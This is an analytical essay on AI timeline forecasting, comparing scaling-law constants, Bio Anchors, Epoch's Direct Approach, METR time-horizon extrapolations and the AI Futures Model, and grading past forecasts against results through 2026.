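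The usual reply is that small improvements in loss can be disproportionately valuable. In Interconnects' example, raising per-step reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the success rate on a 1,000-step task from 37% to 90%, which could turn an unusable product into a dependable one. The losses of OpenAI's models also support this view. Accuracy, as Ord defines it, rose by only 20% between GPT-4 and the models that began to produce new mathematics, although reinforcement learning also contributed to those results.

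For the reasons given in the reply, more compute can improve usefulness more than it improves loss, but the improvement can still take a lot of compute. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% means cutting errors tenfold. If errors fall only as fast as Hoffmann's reducible loss, that takes nearly three million times more compute. Affordable progress therefore depends on better algorithms and reinforcement learning, or on errors at the steps that matter falling much faster than the average.

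Ord accepts much of this. He thinks the early advocates of scaling were impressed because companies could increase spending so much, and because even a very expensive system would be worth building if it could do more than half of all human work. Financial returns could also grow faster than technical measures of quality. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, developers can keep scaling along a very unfavourable curve until they run short of power, chips or data.

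## Turning the laws into dates

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report used the human brain to estimate how much compute a sufficiently capable system would take to train, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimated it from the reducible loss. Several forecasts since 2025 instead fit a curve to measured capability and extend it. Each approach assumes a functional form at a different step.

### Training data in Bio Anchors

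*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking bioanchors*, explains that the report treats compute as a key bottleneck, which turns a vague question about ability into one about FLOP.

About two-thirds of the report's weight is on a calculation that starts with the brain. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does per second and assumed that a transformative model would need a broadly similar amount to run. That sets the model's parameter count, N. A power law then gives the number of training examples, and the last step multiplies by the length of each example:

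C = F · H · K · N^0.8

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, H is the length of an example in subjective seconds, and K·N^0.8 is the number of examples. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount is three or four words, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

The length H, which Cotra called the horizon, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning to run a research project might take months of experience per example. Cotra put 15% of the weight on horizons of seconds to minutes, 30% on hours to weeks and 20% on months to years. The middle of the longest range is about a million times the middle of the shortest. If compute doubles every nine months, that difference alone shifts the forecast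 date by 15 years.

The exponent of 0.8 was the centre of a range, and it is close to the 0.74 that Kaplan's team estimated for how fast data must grow to prevent overfitting. Hoffmann's results support an exponent of about 1. In the comments on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a forum post about the Chinchilla paper, Jacob Hilton calculated the effect of changing only the exponent. If transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they need 100,000 times as many examples instead of 10,000 times as many. Training then takes ten times as much compute, which adds two and a half years at the same doubling time.

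The constant K changes too. Cotra's median for a model with a trillion parameters was about 160 billion examples, while Hoffmann's team recommended 21.2 trillion tokens for a model of that size. For 100 trillion parameters, the old law gives 6 trillion examples and the new one gives 2,100 trillion, about 340 times as many. At the short end of the horizon range, where an example is roughly a token, this increase causes a delay of more than six years. The whole forecast is delayed by less, because some of the report's other anchors don't use this law and because Cotra's range for the exponent already included 1.

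A more efficient way to train pushes the Bio Anchors date back, which seems odd. In the thread, nostalgebraist replied that Chinchilla should shorten real timelines even though it lengthens the Bio Anchors one. Bio Anchors bases the parameter count on the brain, so its date depends on when a model that takes enough compute to run can be trained. It doesn't account for how much better that model becomes when trained on more text.

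By contrast, a forecast based on loss moves more than a year earlier, because under Hoffmann's equation the best split of compute between model size and training data reaches Gopher's predicted loss with 28% of the compute Gopher used. A Bio Anchors forecaster could make a similar correction by lowering N, arguing that a smaller, better-trained model can do the same work. But the forecaster couldn't use the brain to estimate how much to lower N.

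Cotra's median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the forecast underestimated the growth of effective compute, an error in the inputs rather than the power law.

### The Direct Approach and its need for a floor

In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a method that doesn't rely on comparisons with the human brain. In this method, a hypothetical judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it.

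An ideal judge knows the true probability p of each token in human writing, as well as the probability q that the model gives it. Each token of human text adds ln(p/q) to the evidence for a human author. The model's loss, L, is the average of −ln q. If the irreducible loss E really is the entropy of human text, it is the average of −ln p. The average evidence per token is therefore L − E, the reducible loss. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence, so

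tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

A human judge notices less than an ideal one, so Epoch took the amount of text an ideal judge would need and multiplied it by a factor for how much more a person needs. The forecaster then chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper. If experts can't tell the model's papers from human ones of that length, the model can do whatever part of research consists of writing such papers. Epoch treated the compute needed to reach that point as an upper bound, since a model might do useful research long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's.

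The table gives an example for a 10,000-token paper, with an invented factor of 50 for the human judge. Passing this test requires a reducible loss of 0.011 nats. The dates again start from MAI-Base-2's compute at the end of 2026, but here compute grows fivefold a year.

| | Hoffmann's constants | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.126 | 0.081 |
| Tokens a human judge needs at that loss | 870 | 1,400 |
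| Compute to pass for 10,000 tokens (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10³² | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| Date | late 2036 | late 2033 |

The compute differs by a factor of nearly 100.

Without a value for E, the method gives no answer, because a developer can measure L but not L − E. If a model has a measured loss of 1.90 nats, a human judge needs about 250 tokens to identify it if E is 1.46, 520 if E is 1.69, 1,400 if E is 1.82 and 5,500 if E is 1.88. All four values of E lie within the range that different fits to Hoffmann's runs allow. Under a pure power law, E is zero, so the whole loss counts as evidence against the model. For the model to go unidentified for 10,000 tokens, its total loss would have to fall to 0.011 nats, which takes about 10⁶⁸ FLOP under Kaplan's law. This figure is meaningless, since no model could reach such a loss.

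The approach also fits current training methods less well than those of 2023. A model trained with reinforcement learning could be easy to tell apart from human experts and still do better research than they do.

### Swapping one set of constants for another

In the Direct Approach, a model that passes for ten times as many tokens needs a tenth of the reducible loss. With the best split between parameters and data, cutting reducible loss tenfold multiplies compute by

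10^((α+β)/(αβ))

where α and β are the size and data exponents. Hoffmann's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give 10^6.51. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a higher data exponent, which lowers the power to 5.61. For Kaplan's compute law, added for contrast, the power is 1/0.05, or 20.

| Law | Compute needed for a tenfold cut | Years if compute grows fivefold a year | Years if compute doubles every nine months |
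|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's constants | 3.3 million times | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Epoch's refit | 0.41 million times | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Kaplan's pure power law | 10²⁰ times | 28.6 | 49.8 |

(Hoffmann's unrounded exponents lower the first row to 2.9 million times and 9.2 years.)

Replacing Hoffmann's constants with the refit moves the forecast date 1.3 years earlier at the faster growth rate and 2.2 years earlier at the slower one. The growth rate makes a larger difference than the choice between these two fits. Fivefold growth is on the high side for physical compute alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A forecaster can justify fivefold growth by also counting better algorithms, or by assuming that developers will put a growing share of their chips into a single training run.

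The refit looks more optimistic than Hoffmann's law in the table only because the target is set as a fraction of the reducible loss. At MAI-Base-2's compute, Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.82 nats for the best split, and the refit gives 1.90. A tenfold cut in reducible loss lowers these to 1.706 and 1.825. Hoffmann's law therefore already gives, at today's compute, the loss that the refit predicts in eight years. The loss that Hoffmann's law predicts in nine years is below the refit's floor of 1.817, so no amount of compute would reach it under the refit.

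The ranking of Kaplan's law also depends on the target. If compute grows fivefold a year, its exponent of 0.05 means that a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 29 years. But a curve with that exponent starting at 1.82 nats needs only 3.6 times more compute to fall to 1.706, which takes ten months at the same growth rate. If a forecaster reports only a date, without saying whether the target is a fixed loss or a share of the reducible loss, readers can't tell which law is the optimistic one.

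### Extending METR's time horizon

A forecaster can also fit capability directly to calendar date instead of predicting it from loss. METR's time horizon is the most popular measure for this because it covers models from 2019 onward and because its unit, the time a task takes a skilled person, seems to stay meaningful at high values. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with faster growth since 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months.

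An exponential has a constant doubling time. A piecewise fit changes to another doubling time at some date. In one common faster-than-exponential form, each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, so if the first takes T, then n doublings take

T · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The total time for n doublings never exceeds T/(1 − q), however large n becomes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, q is 0.9 and the horizon becomes infinite after 10T, or ten times the length of the first doubling.

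The table starts from an assumed horizon of five hours at the beginning of 2026. Its two targets are a work-month of 167 hours and 100 work-years of 2,000 hours each. These roughly span the requirements forecasters have considered for automating all of a company's coding.

| Assumed growth | One month | 100 years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | late 2028 | late 2034 | never |
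| Doubling every 3.5 months | mid-2027 | mid-2030 | never |
| Every 3.5 months during 2026, then every 7 | late 2027 | late 2033 | never |
| First doubling 7 months, each 10% shorter | mid-2028 | autumn 2030 | late 2031 |
| First doubling 3.5 months, each 10% shorter | early 2027 | spring 2028 | late 2028 |

The dates differ by less than two years for the one-month target and by more than six years for the 100-year target. The choice of target also matters much less under faster-than-exponential growth, because raising it from one month to 100 years delays the date by only 14 months in the last row, compared with six years in the first.

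The argument for a faster-than-exponential curve is theoretical. If AI systems will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, their horizon must become infinite, and an exponential never does so in finite time. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or that the same formula describes the whole path from a few hours to infinity.

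Growth could also slow. The shorter doubling times began while companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, and that pace can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute. If the horizon depends on compute, and OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI could start completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend.

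### Eight curves for the same scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several of these forms on past data. It used four measures of capability, which were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight candidate curves ran from a straight line, through a quadratic and an exponential, to a hyperbola:

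y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. Because the time horizon is already in logarithms, a straight line there means exponential growth and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

To compare the curves, Epoch fitted each one to the early data and measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cutoff. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

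Epoch AI also checked whether a different curve would rank first if it left out single observations or short blocks of data. Several faster-than-linear curves predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one curve, and a six-month test provides little evidence about which curve will hold for ten years.

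Different functional forms fitted to the same scores on the public index soon give different forecasts. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini 136.6 in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. A broken line, a quadratic and a hyperbola can each pass exactly through those three points. A single straight line through the first and last misses the middle one by six points. The target of 200 in the last column is arbitrary.

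| Curve | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | 169 | 180 | late 2029 |
| Broken line | 171 | 186 | late 2028 |
| Quadratic | 174 | 198 | early 2028 |
| Hyperbola | 179 | 244 | mid-2027 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite in spring 2029. Three data points can't show which curve is right, and Epoch's real fits use many more. New models will soon test the extreme forms, because the hyperbola is eight points above the broken line at the end of 2026. Telling the broken line from the quadratic will take longer.

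A forecaster also has to choose which of the two straight lines to extend. Epoch AI measured growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Extending the 14 makes sense if reasoning training was a lasting change in how companies improve models. If it was a single improvement, with most of the gains already made, growth should return towards 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted a break by date and found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the April date is accurate, reasoning models can't have been the whole cause, though break dates estimated from so few models are uncertain by months.

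### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecast built on the time horizon is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of the coding at a leading AI company. The model then projects how soon AI systems would take over the rest of AI research and reach superintelligence.

The forecaster starts with METR's trend, chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and converts it into effective compute. The conversion depends on a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A value of 1 makes the horizon a power law in effective compute, a value below 1 makes it grow faster, and a value above 1 makes it grow more slowly. The model then projects effective compute from the growth of chips, staff and research, and adds a feedback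 loop in which partial automation speeds up the research. Running the model thousands of times with different parameter values gives a distribution of dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reported that the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 with his preferred faster-than-exponential setting and in 2034 with an exponential, with everything else unchanged. An exponential with a shorter doubling time of about four months gives 2030. A reader of a critique by the blogger titotal set the parameter that controls the form to 1 on the model's website and got 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, found that the parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

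| Setting | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values, faster than exponential | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's values, exponential with a 4-month doubling | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's values, exponential | 2034 |
| Exponential, as set by titotal's reader | 2042 |
| Range from varying the shape parameter, METR's note | 2028 to 2049 |

All these dates come from one model and one benchmark. The last two rows don't use Kokotajlo's other values, so only the first three isolate the effects of the form and the doubling time. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other values should be held fixed, because someone who believes in an exponential should probably interpret long horizons differently and might choose another requirement for the Automated Coder.

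The effect of the functional form also depends on the rest of the model. In the simpler model behind *AI 2027*, with median values, a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone) arrived in January 2027 if the horizon grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if it grew exponentially, a difference of only 20 months. That model assumed that AI systems would greatly speed up research before reaching the milestone. It also left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. Such strong feedback reduces the time needed to cover the last part of any curve.

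Correcting the feedback was the largest single change in the new model. The median date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from weaker effects of automation, and about one year each came from slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and new parameter values. AI Futures Project says improvements in modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

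New evidence then made the forecast dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new models kept up the fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, but it rests on a judgement about what the benchmark means rather than a measurement.

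### Anchoring on speed-ups instead

Kwa mainly objects that nobody can define very long horizons well enough to estimate the shape parameter. METR has few tasks that take people more than a day, and measuring human performance on longer ones is expensive. It is also unclear what a century-long coding task would be. AI Futures Project accepts much of this in a later update. It calls the uncertainty about the required horizon and the disagreement over whether the trend is faster than exponential "huge weaknesses", and adds two other ways to set the requirement.

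One extrapolation uses revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32, the value the full model implies, adds less than four months, so the choice of threshold matters far less than it does for time horizons.

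The starting value matters more. Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift is 1.04, from a METR experiment that probably underestimated it. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months instead of 21. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, and one about seven months earlier had a median of 1.25. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but if their bias stays constant, the growth between surveys is still informative.

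Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures Model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out the time horizon. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do, f, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. People do the remaining tasks, and they are the bottleneck, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. If f is a logistic function, a line of algebra turns this into

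uplift − 1 = (E/E₀)^v

where E is effective compute, E₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further tasks follow. The logistic curve for automation is therefore a power law for uplift, with v as its exponent.

This exponent is as important here as α and β are in a law for loss. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises uplift minus 1 from 1 to 99. Kwa considers values of 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, which were mostly educated guesses. The increase takes about 1,000 times more effective compute at the low end and about 240 million times more at the high end. At Kwa's starting growth rates, 5 times a year for algorithms and 2.6 times a year for compute, that would take 2.7 years or 7.5 years. In the full model, automation shortens these periods by speeding up work on algorithms, while slower compute growth after 2029 lengthens them. The model's median date for 99% automation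 of AI research is late 2032.

METR's note describes several of its assumptions as deliberately conservative. One is that AI never automates 100% of the work, because a logistic curve only approaches its ceiling. The AI Futures Model's default ceiling for coding is 105%, a number that Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. With the same midpoint and slope, a curve with a 105% ceiling reaches 100% when a curve with a 100% ceiling is at 95%. Whether a model gives a date for full automation can therefore depend on a five-point difference in the assumed ceiling, which no present data could detect.

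Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or governments or companies deliberately slow it. In his tests, a later date required both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns to research. But those tests varied only the parameters and kept the logistic form. Kwa also could not check that form against history, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. If the last few percent of research tasks are much harder for AI than the first half, the power law in uplift will stop holding at a point that can't be predicted from measurements of the first half.

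The AI Futures forecasters found that their three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this somewhat encouraging because he had chosen the parameters without working out the results. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members might still have chosen values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because all three methods use the same model of effective compute. If chips or research staff grow more slowly than that model assumes, all three dates will be later.

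## What forecasters got wrong

A forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date can be wrong because the forecaster assumed the wrong scaling curve, because compute or data grew at an unexpected rate, or because models at a given loss were more or less capable than the forecaster expected. Telling these causes apart requires data on compute, training data, loss and capability, and developers publish so little of it that the causes of most recent errors can't be fully separated.

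Some older errors are easier to classify. The oversized models of 2020 to 2022 came from a wrong exponent in Kaplan's allocation rule. Villalobos and colleagues first expected high-quality text to run out by 2024 because they counted too little web text as usable, which is an error in the inputs. Cotra's Bio Anchors report made both kinds of error. Its data law made the forecast date too early, while its projection of effective compute made it too late. Its median date of 2050 is still far off, so for now critics can assess only the individual parts of the forecast.

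### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against results. The forecasts came from his own March 2025 article, public statements by company leaders, and LEAP, a panel he joined that August.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
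| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
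| Year AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, even though he expected more than most of the panel. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd calls their error small and suggests that when they said six months, listeners should have expected six to 18 months. A threefold delay matters little for next year's models but would turn a ten-year forecast into a thirty-year one.

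The ranking is rough because Todd chose the questions, and because the company leaders made loose public statements while panel members had to give numbers.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, which was an error about the shape of the curve. He also misread how benchmark scores rise, which was an error in the link function. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. Starting from 2%, doubling the odds eight times gives a score of 84%, while adding two points eight times gives only 18%. Both mistakes lowered the FrontierMath forecast, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the 32% figure alone.

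Forecasters were most wrong about mathematical research. The median of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as OpenAI's *the work now within reach* describes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for two reasons. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and he had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than finding new ideas. The second reason was a mistake about how benchmark scores relate to ability, and it would have misled him even if he had predicted the FrontierMath scores perfectly.

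### The wall of late 2024

In late 2024, several news organisations reported that AI companies were getting diminishing returns from making their models bigger. Many articles then declared that AI had hit a wall (Lovely, *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, had used the phrase in 2022, a year before GPT-4, and headline writers used it again when GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025.

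The reports described a real stall, at least at OpenAI, which according to gw had failed to scale up pretraining. Commentators inferred that scaling itself had stopped working, but outsiders lacked the loss and compute figures to test this. Diminishing returns were not evidence for it, because every scaling law predicts them.

To show that a scaling law has failed, someone has to train a model with a known amount of compute and find its loss well above the fitted curve. If OpenAI's training runs failed or never grew as planned, forecasters got the inputs wrong, and the law may still have held. GPT-4.5's clearly lower loss in early 2025 and the much faster fall in loss in 2026 both favour this explanation.

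Many people also inferred that capability would stall along with pretraining. They were wrong about how the two were linked. OpenAI had just released o1, and reasoning models soon raised capability scores faster than before.

Some people who expected reinforcement learning to work were too optimistic about its timing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 50% success by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, faster than before but without the jump Greenblatt had thought possible.

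Lovely argues that predictions of a wall failed because, although each technique follows an S-curve, researchers keep developing new techniques, and the curves together produce a smooth exponential. This explanation fits the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also implies that the overall trend depends on new techniques arriving at a steady rate, which no fit to past scores can guarantee.

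In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to tools such as code interpreters and verification programs instead of larger models. If he is right, forecasters who extended the capability trend were correct for reasons that have little to do with scaling laws.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that current measures can settle such disputes. Calling progress exponential, or saying that it has hit a wall, requires a scale on which each extra point is the same amount of improvement, as on a thermometer, and no measure of AI capability has that property. The objection is weaker for dated forecasts of a particular score, which can be checked regardless of what the score means.

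### Two scenarios and their grades

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checks each claim in the story and finds that the technical predictions mostly held up. Kokotajlo foresaw that chatbots would reason in written notes and then act as agents, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. AI propaganda was less of a problem than he had feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological networks.

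Those failures occurred at a further step in forecasting, which is predicting what people will do with AI from what it can do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives another example. In 2025 many people expected software output to increase enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users remain unclear.

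*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, events the scenario places between January and December 2027 would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, so a modest delay doesn't contradict their actual forecasts.

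The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The models may have improved more slowly than expected, or the benchmark may get much harder near the top, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was too high, mainly because one of its inputs, the starting value for early 2025, was too high.

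The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s time-horizon forecast depends on which curve one checks. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% success. A reader replied that the graph in *AI 2027* showed four hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the forecast's faster-than-exponential form. But that curve was drawn incorrectly. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind it, which is consistent with the faster-than-exponential form.

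### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete are far too high. Naam converted the capability-index scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR time horizons and compared these with horizons for research work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

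Naam also converted the score of the best model available on 1 September 2026 into a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. The first two rows below show the success rates for two ranges of task length, as listed in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other rows come from a logistic curve, the type METR fits, drawn through those two rates with each range placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

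| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Horizon at 80% success, if 15% of tasks are impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

The October horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so the low internal figure is believable. Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening because the internal horizon grows so slowly, depends on the assumed curve. The same success rates give a doubling time of 5 months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%. Critics objected that some delegated tasks may be impossible, and if 15% of them are, the horizon for the remaining tasks doubles in 7 months instead of 19. Two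 data points for each month are too few to determine whether the maximum success rate is 85% or 100%.

Mixing very different tasks also lowers the horizon at 80% success. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs trained models. When agents fail that often in one job category, their average success rate can stay below 80% even for short tasks.

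Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam had matched them to each company's own models, but it could explain why the ratios for the best available model are about four times as large.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its horizon as a measure of real work. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether they were completed successfully. The people who timed them knew little about the project beforehand, so they took longer than an experienced employee would, which lengthens the horizon. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A 33-fold gap is within that expected range, and the 26.7-hour figure is above the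 reliable limit. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against forecasters who link the benchmark to real work by reading it as a measure of ordinary research, but much weaker evidence about the rate of growth.

### An acceleration that forecasters thought unlikely

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7.

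METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion, so it is still unclear whether the functional form or the inputs were wrong.

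They also put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in July the quantities in the scenario had been advancing at 75% of the predicted pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also puts progress months ahead of the scenario. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow depends on which quantity is graded.

The forecasters may also have corrected forecasts that were not wrong, because the outcome is an estimate. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. On the forum page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that each company's progress sped up only once, by about a factor of two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speed-up, because agents were still too weak. The second could have happened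 because Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later.

Evidence from other companies also raises doubts. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) observes that OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of coding agents while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Both companies could be behind Anthropic, but OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that a doubling at Anthropic and nothing visible at OpenAI would be surprising.

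### Trend lines over months and decades

Simple extrapolation did well in this period only for forecasters who chose the right stretch of data. METR reports that the seven-month doubling trend from Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Extending that trend from GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success gives about two hours by the end of 2026, a worse forecast than the three hours most forecasters expected. A four-month doubling time gives 6.7 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six, which Todd considers on track.

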